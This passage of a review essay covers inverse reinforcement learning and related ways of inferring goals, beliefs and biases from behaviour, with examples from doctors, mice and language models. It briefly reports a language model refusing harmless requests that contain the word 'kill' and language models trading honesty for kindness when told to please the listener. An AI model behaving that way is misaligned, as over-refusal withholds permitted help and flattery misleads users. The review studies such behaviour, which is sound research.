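If the analyst chooses the possible goals in advance, the inferred reward is much easier to read. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In their experiment, somebody has baked a cake that deserves between one and five stars, and the language model chooses one of eight phrases to describe it, such as "not amazing". The probability of a phrase u for a cake with s stars is

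P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre])

U_inf is the log of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating, and U_soc is the number of stars the listener would expect. U_pre measures how well the phrase conveys φ, the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights ω show how much each goal matters, and α shows how consistently the speaker pursues them.

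Suppose the cake deserves one star, α is 4, and the speaker chooses between "terrible" and "not amazing". After "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars. After "not amazing", the listener gives one star a probability of 25% and expects 2.5 stars. If we ignore the third goal, a speaker with weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness gets 0.7 × log 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.20 from "terrible" and −0.22 from "not amazing", and chooses "terrible" about 85% of the time. With the weights reversed, the speaker chooses "not amazing" about 90% of the time.

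Murthy and colleagues also asked each language model which phrases were literally true of which ratings, and used the answers when they inferred the weights. This makes an analyst less likely to mistake an unusual belief for an unusual goal, as happened with the misinformed doctor.

They fitted the model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. A little reasoning before the answer raised φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), by about 0.23, and more reasoning made no further difference. Instructions to make the listener feel good lowered φ sharply, and the language models responded to them more strongly than people had. In a separate experiment on two smaller open models, the weights changed most in the first quarter of fine-tuning, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

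The check on the fit is rather weak. The average squared error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, but a model can beat random parameters and still include the wrong goals. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals they used may not be the best ones for describing language models.

### What an action-level explanation would look like

For a language model, an action-level explanation would connect features of the prompt to features of the response. One such explanation might be that the model refuses requests containing the word "kill", even when the user wants to stop a computer program. IR³ can show that training rewarded refusal templates, but predicting which harmless requests the model will refuse requires knowing which features of the prompt lead to refusal.

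The cake experiment is small enough to explain completely with a table of the language model's actions. The table would have 40 entries, showing how often the language model chooses each of the eight phrases for each of the five ratings, while the cognitive model has five parameters. A reader can look up in the table what the language model tends to say about a one-star cake. The parameters offer a reason, but the reader has to work out how a listener would interpret each phrase.

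None of these studies compares an account based on prompts with an inferred reward, and there may be no direct comparison yet. The closest is a test in which Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some examples and tried to detect which ones. A toxicity classifier applied to the outputs ranked an altered example above a clean one about 55% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 63% to 70% for the average inferred reward and 86% to 88% for the uncertainty about the reward. But a toxicity classifier is a poor stand-in for an action-level explanation, because it isn't designed to notice irrelevant keywords and doesn't describe how prompts lead to responses.

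### Agents that take many steps

Planning matters again when the analyst wants to explain parts of a response. *rePIRL* (2026), a method for training models to reason, treats each token as an action that adds to the text so far. The dynamics are then completely predictable, but a token early in a proof may be useful only because of what it allows later.

The same is true of an agent that moves around. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the open model GPT-OSS-20B found its way through small mazes drawn in text. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted nearly all of these moves, but only by working out the route to the key, then the door, then the goal.

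The assigned goal explained less of the agent's behaviour in mazes where the key was useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. An analyst could explain those mistakes at the level of actions, by saying that the agent tends to drift towards keys, or could add a small reward for keys.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to the same language model in a similar maze. They inferred a value for each state and assumed that the agent prefers moves that lead to states with higher values. These values can account for later steps, so a reader can compare the four possible moves without planning. But the predictions were poor. Guessing would get 25% of held-out moves right. Values based on the model's internal activity before it reasoned about a move predicted 29%, and values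 based on its activity after reasoning predicted 45%.

Knowing what the agent believes doesn't always help either. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it.

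## Inferring goals, beliefs and limitations together

When a language model correctly reports a wall and then tries to walk through it, neither its goal nor its belief explains the mistake. The explanation may instead be a limit on how reliably the model turns what it knows into actions. Doctors have limits too, so Jarrett and colleagues treat rewards and policies as only two of the things an analyst could infer.

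### A planner and its inverse

The inverse decision modelling framework pairs a planner, which turns parameters into behaviour, with an *inverse planner*, which infers parameters from behaviour. Behaviour here means the probability of each possible sequence of observations and actions.

In ordinary IRL, the reward function is the only parameter to infer. INTERPOLE also fits the framework, although its planner does no real planning. Its parameters are decision boundaries and beliefs about the tests.

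Jarrett and colleagues divide the parameters into normative ones, which the analyst fixes, and descriptive ones, which the computer infers. The analyst has to fix some of them because behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's goals.

IRL would explain the doctor's decision to stop testing at a lead of two by a penalty of about 50 for mistakes. If the hospital considers a mistake 100 times as bad as a test, however, the best lead is four. Its analyst could fix the reward at that value and ask why the doctor stops early. The doctor may overrate the test.

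Running the inverse planner on the recorded behaviour, and then the planner on the result, gives a *projection* of that behaviour, the closest match that the chosen kind of model can produce. Suppose the planner can represent only doctors who require the same lead for treating a patient as for sending one home. It can't exactly represent a doctor who treats at a lead of two but waits for a lead of three before sending anyone home. The projection would be a doctor with equal leads, and the analyst can compare it with the records to see how much of the behaviour it misses.

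As with INTERPOLE, the claim is only that the clinician behaves as if the parameters were true. Jarrett and colleagues warn that the interpretation is worthless if the projection predicts the clinician's actions poorly.

### Three penalties

Their main example is inverse bounded rational control. It describes an agent that maximises

expected total reward − α × D(actions) − β × D(model) − η × D(beliefs)

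Each D is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose a doctor would by default test or treat with equal probability, but actually tests 86% of the time. The divergence is 0.86 × log(0.86/0.5) + 0.14 × log(0.14/0.5), or about 0.29. It would be zero if the doctor kept to the default.

D(actions) measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default such as a clinical guideline. With this penalty, the best policy is

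π(a | b) ∝ default(a) × exp(q(b, a)/α)

After one positive result, the original doctor valued testing again 1.8 points more than treating. If those values stay fixed and the default favours neither action, the doctor tests again 86% of the time at α = 1 and 54% of the time at α = 10. Jarrett and colleagues call 1/α the agent's *flexibility*. As flexibility increases, the agent goes from following the default whatever the evidence to always taking the best action.

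D(model) concerns the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. The analyst supplies a neutral view, and an optimistic agent gives more weight than that view does to versions of the world in which it expects to do well. Suppose the neutral view is that a doctor's test is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80% accurate, and each step up makes the doctor's expected future 2 points better. The doctor's weights on the three possibilities are then proportional to 1, exp(2/β) and exp(4/β). At β = 1, the doctor expects an average accuracy of 79%. At β = 1,000, the average is the neutral 70%. *Optimism* is 1/β, so a high β means very little optimism, and a negative β means pessimism.

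D(beliefs) measures how surprising it is to move from one belief to the next. An agent with a high η still updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it is averse to surprise. In the simulations, such an agent made a diagnosis on less evidence. The agent in ordinary IRL has none of these limitations, so its α and η are close to zero and its β is very large.

To fit the model, the computer repeatedly tries small random changes to α, β and η, and tends to keep those that make the recorded actions more probable. This avoids the gradients in Hüyük and colleagues' Proposition 1, but the computer still has to solve a planning problem for each change, and it tried at least 10,000 changes per fit. That was feasible because the patients in these examples had only two or three possible conditions.

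### Two reasons for stopping early

Jarrett and colleagues infer more than a reward function because a reward function doesn't show an agent's biases. They demonstrate this with simulated doctors whose test is right 70% of the time. A doctor loses 1 point for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. An unbiased doctor who sees only positive results diagnoses the disease after three, when its probability is 93%.

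Two biased doctors tend to stop testing after only two positive results, when the probability is really 84%. One is an optimist, with β = 1.25, who overrates the test. A doctor who thought the test was right 80% of the time would be 94% sure after two positives. The other, with η = 75, reads the evidence correctly but needs less certainty to stop. The method distinguished the two biases using 1,000 simulated cases.

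The researchers then applied IRL to the same behaviour. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. IRL estimated this ratio at 2.70 for the optimist and 2.60 for the other doctor, with margins of about 0.3. An analyst would wrongly conclude that each doctor cares too little about mistakes.

The comparison favours the new method because the researchers gave it the correct rewards, while IRL had to infer them. Fixing the rewards can also cause the opposite error. If a doctor really considered a wrong diagnosis only 2.7 times as bad as a correct one is good, but the analyst fixed the ratio at 3.6, the doctor's priorities could look like optimism.

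### Optimism about Alzheimer's patients

This problem matters more with real doctors, whose rewards nobody knows. For the ADNI records of brain scans, Jarrett and colleagues deducted 1 point for each scan and gave 2.5 points for becoming more than 90% certain of any diagnosis. They then inferred β for all patients and for three groups at higher risk.

| Patients | β | Optimism (1/β) |
|---|---|---|
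| All | 3.86 | 0.26 |
| Carriers of the ApoE4 risk gene | 602 | 0.0017 |
| Women | 921 | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 2,265 | 0.0004 |

They conclude that clinicians are much less optimistic about the groups at higher risk, which they say agrees with medical knowledge about the risk factors. They also say that clinicians are even less optimistic about patients over 75 than about women, but the difference means little because optimism is practically zero for both. (In the simulations, they used β = 1,000 for a neutral doctor.) They give no margins of error for these figures, and no separate figures for men or younger patients.

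The result also depends on the choice of reward. A reward based only on certainty about the three diagnoses assigns no value to a scan that rules out a tumour, so the model could wrongly classify a sensible scan as biased.

### How this fits with the case against rewards

The three researchers who proposed this framework also wrote *Explaining by Imitating*, the source of the case against rewards. The positions are compatible because both papers object to explaining behaviour by an inferred reward alone, and both allow for the doctor's beliefs being wrong. In the medical example, the analyst specifies the reward function as a standard, and the computer infers how the doctor falls short of it.

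With a chosen reward as the standard, an audit can reveal faults in common practice itself, provided that the reward is right. INTERPOLE's audit could detect only departures from common practice. Jarrett and colleagues show an ADNI patient who could apparently have been diagnosed much earlier if the clinician had followed the best policy for the chosen reward.

The objection about indirectness still applies. A reader who knows the reward, α, β and η has to solve a harder planning problem than before to predict what the doctor will do. Jarrett and colleagues solve it by computer and plot the probability of each action against the doctor's belief, so the reader ends up looking at decision boundaries, much as with INTERPOLE.

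### Goals that change along the way

The simulated doctors want the same thing throughout a case, but a thirsty mouse probably wants something else once it has had a drink. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied records of two groups of ten mice that had moved freely for seven hours around a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one passage.

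Inferring a separate reward for every location at every moment would require estimating too many numbers. Ashwood and colleagues instead assume that there are a few "goal maps", each giving a fixed reward for every location, and that the weight on each map drifts slowly over time. With two maps and 50 time steps, this leaves 354 numbers to estimate instead of 6,350. For the thirsty mice, the researchers inferred one map that rewarded reaching the water and another that rewarded going home.

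*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gradual drift with sudden switches. In its model, an animal has one of a few intentions at any moment, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends only on the current intention.

The computer estimates the rewards and the switches between intentions by expectation-maximisation, as in INTERPOLE, with the intention as the hidden quantity. Suppose a mouse is 60% likely to be thirsty and 40% likely to be heading home, and it turns towards the water. If a thirsty mouse would do this 90% of the time and a homeward one 20%, the probability of thirst rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%. The full calculation also uses the moves before and after. The computer then re-estimates the reward function for each intention, giving more weight to the steps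 where that intention was probable.

A model with two intentions best balanced fit and simplicity for both groups of mice in the labyrinth. The thirsty mice first went straight to the water and later returned to the entrance, and they were more likely to switch from seeking water to leaving than the other way round. The other group explored first and then also returned to the entrance.

Zhu and colleagues' model predicted the mice's moves better than the model with gradual drift, and they take this as evidence that intentions change in steps. But part of the advantage doesn't come from switching, because their method also did better in a simulated grid when both methods assumed a single, unchanging reward.

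They also studied nine mice that had to choose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The correct spout changed once a mouse had been choosing well for a while. They settled on three intentions for these mice. In "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. In "disengaged", it stayed after a success but chose at random after an error. In "exploration", it switched sides whatever had just happened. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under exploitation, compared with 64% and 56% under the other two intentions.

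These descriptions are easy to understand, but they explain behaviour at the level of actions. Zhu and colleagues inferred a reward function for each intention and then explained the intentions by the resulting policies.

### Memory, and the number of intentions

A mouse's current intention probably depends on more than its previous one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of switching intentions depend on where the animal is, and the reward depend on where it has recently been. For example, a mouse far from the water port has probably not drunk for some time and may be getting thirsty again. Including even one previous location in each state increases the labyrinth's 127 states to 16,129, so this approach can't include a long history.

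*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to summarise the whole history and estimate the current intention. Its model predicted behaviour in the labyrinth better than Ke and colleagues' model, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73. If these are averages per move, as their size suggests, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of about 52% and 48%, respectively.

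They also applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four intentions, the method divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments. Adding more intentions kept improving predictions on held-out recordings.

| Number of intentions | Mice in the labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
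| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues stopped at four intentions for the robot because further ones captured brief gripper movements that they couldn't name. They chose three for the mice, partly because they judged that the improvement levelled off from four onwards, although the scores kept rising. Zhu and colleagues found that two or three intentions were reasonable for the mice at the spouts, and chose three with "biological interpretability" in mind. The number of goals in both studies therefore partly reflects what the researchers could interpret.

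Rewards are also harder to infer outside a maze. Sheng and colleagues had to sort the robot's camera images into 2,048 groups and its movements into 32 before they could apply their method. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes behaviour through recurring patterns and then infers the changing rewards behind them, but inferring the rewards is practical only when the states are discrete.

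### Whether a reader can use the extra parameters

The numbers for flexibility (α), optimism (β) and adaptivity (η) mean little by themselves, because doubling all three along with every reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. A β of 3.86 therefore can't be interpreted without the reward table, and an analyst can compare two doctors' numbers only by using the same rewards and the same neutral view for both.

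Names can also suggest more than the data support. Zhu and colleagues call the intention to return to the entrance "tired", while Ashwood and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues call much the same behaviour "home". The mice did go back to the entrance, but none of the models measured fatigue. In Sheng and colleagues' model, a network with about 50,000 parameters determines when the intention changes, so a reader can see that the model infers a mouse stopped looking for water, but not what that inference is based on.

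The extra parameters are most useful when they explain a specific difference in behaviour. For example, a doctor might stop one test early because she thinks it is more accurate than it is. A natural remedy would then be to tell her the real error rate. If only a reward had been inferred, the remedy would have seemed to be persuading her to take mistakes more seriously. But if she is also inflexible and averse to surprises, a reader cannot work out the combined effect from the three parameters, and would do better to look at the policy computed from them.

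## Whether observed behaviour fixes a single explanation

A doctor who stops testing early may overrate the test or worry too little about mistakes. The records may not show which explanation is right, and an analyst can state either one clearly, so a readable explanation may still be wrong.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell had already acknowledged in their original paper that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. All policies are then equally good, so whatever the doctor does is optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the doctor's priorities stay the same.

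Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, is more troublesome. Suppose a mouse starts in room A, where the left door leads to room B and the right door to room C, and stays in whichever room it enters. The mouse cares only about a drop of water in the left doorway, worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for room C and 0 for the other rooms.

| Step | Original reward | Change from shaping | Shaped reward |
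|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left door to B | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Take the right door to C | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in C | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

With the rewards in the last column, going right is worth 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 0, and going left is still worth 1. Someone who read that column would think that the mouse loves the right door and dislikes room C. Both sets of rewards predict the same choices, even for a mouse that makes random mistakes, so more recordings of the mouse in these rooms would not help to tell them apart.

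*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review that compares IRL with a similar field in economics, gives an extreme example. If the agent chooses by a softmax, the analyst can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For a doctor who tests 86% of the time and treats 14% of the time, testing gets a reward of −0.15 and treating gets −1.97. This reward always fits perfectly because it is the policy written as logarithms. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a reward function describes what the agent wants, which supports the critics of rewards.

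But the ambiguity has limits. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent that chooses by a softmax over its q-values, and an analyst who knows the dynamics, the discount factor and how consistent the agent is. The analyst can be wrong only about shaping and about how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. For example, a treatment that works half the time could earn 2 when it works and nothing when it fails, or 1 either way. Neither error changes how the reward ranks policies, so the inferred reward is reliable as long as the environment stays the same.

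An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less about its rewards than one that sometimes does. If the doctor in the running example always stops at a lead of two, the penalty for a wrong decision could be anything from about 31 to 54 times the cost of a test.

### When nobody knows how the agent plans

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption made so far that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including rules that do it badly. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is.

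For the doctor who stops at a lead of two, all of these explanations fit:

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor plans |
|---|---|
| Few mistakes and few tests | As well as possible |
| Many mistakes and many tests | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | Follows the rule regardless |
| To follow the rule | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To break the rule | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

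Most people would reject every explanation after the first row as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, can't justify this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A complete explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The last three rows add only a line or two of code to the policy, which puts them among the shortest possible explanations. The second row is about as long as the first, because it only reverses two signs.

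They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be considerably longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and they label it a conjecture. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

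Watching the doctor in more situations doesn't help either, because a doctor who wants to make mistakes but always chooses the worst actions for achieving that goal will behave exactly like a good doctor in every situation.

People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*. In the experiments with moving dots, the researchers supplied one such assumption by telling participants that the aliens were heading for goals.

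An analyst can make an assumption of this kind about the reward and infer the rest, as Jarrett and colleagues did for Alzheimer's scans. Such an assumption is very safe in some settings, such as professional tennis, but no one can be as confident about a doctor's priorities. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis players in which the researchers took the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the servers' beliefs, the researchers could infer how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

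Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a serious problem for anyone who presents an inferred reward as a discovery about what a person wants. It is less of a problem for descriptions of policies. The third row of the table is an action-level explanation with an added reward that explains none of the behaviour.

### When the analyst's assumptions are slightly wrong

Most IRL methods assume that the agent is optimal or chooses actions by some kind of softmax. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when this assumption is false. They suppose unlimited data, so any error comes only from the false assumption about the agent.

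They found that an analyst who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal can infer the wrong reward if the agent departs from that assumption in any way. Under the usual softmax assumption, the inferred reward will have the right best policy as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if its mistakes don't follow the softmax formula. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, the analyst can be wrong only about how consistent the agent is.

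These guarantees don't cover the doctor who overrates the test. Her most common action is sometimes wrong given the test's real error rate, as when she tests a patient she should treat at once.

The 2022 paper also showed that an error in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a reward whose best policy is wrong. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected a small error to do little harm, but in the 2024 paper on sensitivity they proved that this isn't guaranteed.

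For example, suppose the mouse's real discount factor is 0.88 but the analyst assumes 0.9. Under that assumption, the original and shaped rewards both fit the mouse's behaviour perfectly, so the analyst might report the shaped one. But at 0.88, the shaped reward makes going right worth 9 − 7.33, or 1.67, compared with 1 for going left. A mouse with the reported reward should therefore go right, but this mouse goes left. With a larger Φ, the same would happen even if the real discount factor were 0.899.

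To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. With any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, standard methods cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The discount factor is especially worrying because nobody observes it, and estimates for people vary widely. Skalse and Abate also cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, which means that a delay matters more when it is close than when it is far off.

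Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. With two actions available, a softmax agent chooses one 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the other, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. An analyst would need tens of thousands of observations to tell these policies apart, even though the two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders. For reasons like this, no method that assumes a smooth relationship between rewards and behaviour can guarantee any distance below 1.

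These theorems describe the worst case, which may be rare. An analyst who considered only rewards with few non-zero entries would choose the mouse's original reward over the shaped one. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but note that the true reward must be among those that remain. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found experimentally that wrong assumptions can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that the errors shrink as the assumptions improve. When Jarrett and colleagues applied IRL to simulated doctors with biases, the estimated penalty for a wrong diagnosis was about a quarter too low, which is misleading but far from a reversal.

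The theorems also concern agents that can see the state, so they don't directly cover a doctor who relies on test results. Partial observability seems unlikely to make the problem easier, since the analyst can also be wrong about the doctor's beliefs.

### Whether direct descriptions do better

A policy is easier to identify from observed behaviour than a reward. An analyst can count how often doctors take each action after each history of results, and any two accurate policies must agree wherever there are enough cases. But INTERPOLE divides the policy into beliefs and decision boundaries, much as IRL divides it into a planner and a reward, and in both methods more than one division can fit the same behaviour.

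Hüyük and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated the doctor who overrates the test. During training, different combinations of the initial belief and the believed error rates could fit equally well, so they gave INTERPOLE the correct initial belief.

For example, the doctor in the simulation is wrong about the test's error rates, and two negative results take her from 50% to 90% confidence that the patient is healthy. A doctor who knows the real error rates but is optimistic about patients, starting out 80% confident, also reaches 90% after two negatives. Their beliefs differ after a single negative, at 75% and 86%, so other records can help to tell them apart, although the Alzheimer's patients typically had only three visits each.

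Hüyük and colleagues also gave INTERPOLE the correct probabilities of moving between conditions and the correct value of η, which sets how consistent the doctor is, so its success in finding the 90% threshold is weaker evidence than it first appears. Nobody could supply the doctors' true initial belief for the Alzheimer's data, so the audit's finding that 19% of scans were uninformative depends on estimated beliefs and is less certain than a count of who received a scan.

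INTERPOLE can also go wrong if the analyst gives it the wrong list of conditions. Pace and colleagues say that its constraints limit how well it can identify a policy. For example, it failed to recover the rule of treating anyone with a positive result in the last three visits. Suppose one patient has a positive followed by three negatives, and another has three negatives followed by a positive. If the only possible conditions are healthy and sick, and patients never move between them, both histories lead to the same belief, but the doctor treats only the second patient. Allowing patients to recover or fall ill would give recent results more weight, but the belief would still be an awkward substitute for the doctor's rule.

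The format can express the rule, since Hüyük and colleagues show that their kind of model can represent a decision tree if the analyst chooses suitable states. Here, the states could be the number of visits since the last positive result: none, one, two, or more than two. But an analyst would have to know roughly what the rule was before choosing these states. Arnold and colleagues made much the same complaint about choosing states for IRL.

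POETREE doesn't need a list of conditions, but the numbers it uses to summarise a patient's history have no fixed meaning. In the earlier example, a gate added 2m to its total, where m was the history number. Reversing the sign of every m and changing the 2 to −2 would give the same predictions. Because the tree grows one fork at a time, an early fork can also affect the rest of the tree. Training runs that start from different random weights may produce different trees that predict about equally well, and a reader who sees only one could trust its forks too much.

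Defenders of reward-based explanations can fairly say that direct descriptions are ambiguous too. The records best support a statement such as "doctors usually declare the patient healthy after two negatives". Adding "because they are then 90% confident" requires further assumptions, just as an explanation by penalties does.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

Rewards may have an advantage when the environment changes. Suppose the hospital replaces the doctor's test with one that is wrong only 20% of the time. The analyst has studied the doctor only with the old test, and now has to predict how many more results of one kind than the other the doctor will need before she stops testing.

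| Explanation fitted with the old test | Predicted lead with the new test | Confidence at that lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at a lead of two | 2 | 94% |
| Stops at 69% confidence | 1 | 80% |
| Considers a mistake 50 times as bad as a test | 3 | 98% |
| Considers a mistake 40 times as bad as a test | 2 | 94% |

All four explanations fit the doctor's behaviour with the old test. If the doctor plans well and learns how accurate the new test is, a correct reward will give the right prediction, and the 69% threshold will be wrong because a better test makes it worthwhile to be more certain. But if the doctor works from habit, the first row's prediction will be right. The last two rows also show that ambiguity about the reward, which was harmless with the old test, matters with the new one.

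Watching the doctor use both tests would narrow the range of possible penalties. A lead of two with the old test implies a penalty between about 31 and 54. A lead of three with the new one implies a penalty between about 44 and 154, so together they put it between about 44 and 54.

Rawat and Rust report general results of this kind. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that an analyst can recover a reward, up to a constant, by observing the agent in two environments whose dynamics differ enough. Rolland and colleagues (2022) proved that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the inferred reward will transfer to new environments, even if the analyst can't recover the reward completely. A transition matrix lists the probabilities of moving between states, and matrices are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. Both results assume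 that the analyst knows how the agent plans, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

With only one environment, the analyst needs other information. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. If they also know the discount factor and the dynamics, they can calculate all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story is worth 0. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make false predictions about a new situation.

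For example, suppose an experimenter moves the mouse's right door so that it also leads to room B. With the original reward, the mouse should still go left for the water. An analyst who recorded the shaped reward as 9 for the right door would predict that the mouse will go right, since that door no longer leads to the unpleasant room C. The analyst could instead record a separate reward for each combination of door and destination. But the mouse has never gone through the right door into B, so the analyst has no data on what reward to give that combination.

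Some IRL methods try to separate the reward from the shaping. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues (2018), fits one function for the reward and another for Φ. It provably recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that economic problems rarely meet these conditions, and the doctor's problem doesn't either, because running a test itself has a cost.

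AIRL did work well on a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, an agent trained with GAIL failed completely, while one trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl. This is good evidence that a reward can remain useful when the old way of moving no longer works. But the AIRL agent had to learn a new policy from the reward, and a person whose circumstances change may not do the same.

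Economists infer preferences mainly to predict the effects of unprecedented changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate, so past purchases alone aren't enough to predict how people would respond to a much lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

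Analysts who make such predictions usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. But a doctor who overrated the old test may be just as wrong about the new one, and analysts could infer her reward perfectly without learning what she thinks the new test's error rate is.

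## Which kind of explanation people understand better

An analyst who correctly infers a doctor's rewards and beliefs still has to explain them. Critics who call reward functions too indirect are partly making a claim about readers, which experiments could test. Only one study seems to have shown people a reward function next to a direct description of the same doctors' policy, and it asked nine clinicians which they preferred.

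### Nine clinicians and a triangle

Hüyük and colleagues consulted clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. Each saw a short presentation about the Alzheimer's scans, reward functions, beliefs and the belief triangle. The clinicians did not know which method the researchers had developed. They then answered two multiple-choice questions, in each of which they read a hypothesis and chose which of several representations expressed it most easily.

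For one question, the clinicians chose among three views of a patient's history: the latest visit alone, the full record of visits, or INTERPOLE's estimate of how the doctor's beliefs had moved across the triangle. All nine chose the beliefs. This is good evidence that clinicians like to see a history summarised as beliefs, but it doesn't help compare rewards with actions as explanations, because many IRL methods also use beliefs.

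The other question was about the policy. The clinicians chose between a reward function that an IRL method had inferred from the Alzheimer's records and INTERPOLE's decision boundaries. Seven chose the boundaries and two chose the reward function.

Seven of nine clinicians preferred boundaries, which is weak evidence of a general preference. If clinicians had no preference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. The result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 97%. If the true share is 78%, a survey would need about 25 clinicians to have a good chance of showing that it differs from half.

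The wording of the question also matters. One clinician's comments suggest that the question was about how likely the doctor was to order a scan. A reader can get that from the triangle by checking which side of the boundary the doctor's belief is on. The reward function has six numbers, one for each combination of three conditions and two actions, and working out the likelihood of a scan from them requires planning. The clinicians were therefore choosing which format better answered a question about actions. The same clinician chose the boundaries but noted that they do not "convey the information value provided by that investigation". A question about how much doctors value what they learn from a scan might have produced a different result.

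Several comments suggest that the clinicians were comparing a picture with a table. "I always prefer pictures to tables", wrote one who chose the boundaries, and another thought a diagram was always better than none. But an analyst could also draw a reward function as a bar chart or print a policy as a table of beliefs and actions. A third clinician chose the boundaries too, but said that the reward option was closer to what doctors are used to and that the scale on the triangle's sides was hard to interpret.

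The two options also came from different fitted models, the IRL method and INTERPOLE, which rest on different assumptions about the doctors and so may have given different accounts of their behaviour. A clinician could have preferred the account that looked more like sensible practice, whatever its format.

Most importantly, Hüyük and colleagues measured preference rather than comprehension. Nobody had to use either representation to predict whether a particular patient would get a scan, so a clinician who misread the triangle could still have voted for it. One clinician who voted for the boundaries asked whether a boundary must always be parallel to a side of the triangle. It doesn't have to be, and someone who thought it did would misjudge which beliefs lead to a scan.

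### Five clinicians and no reward function

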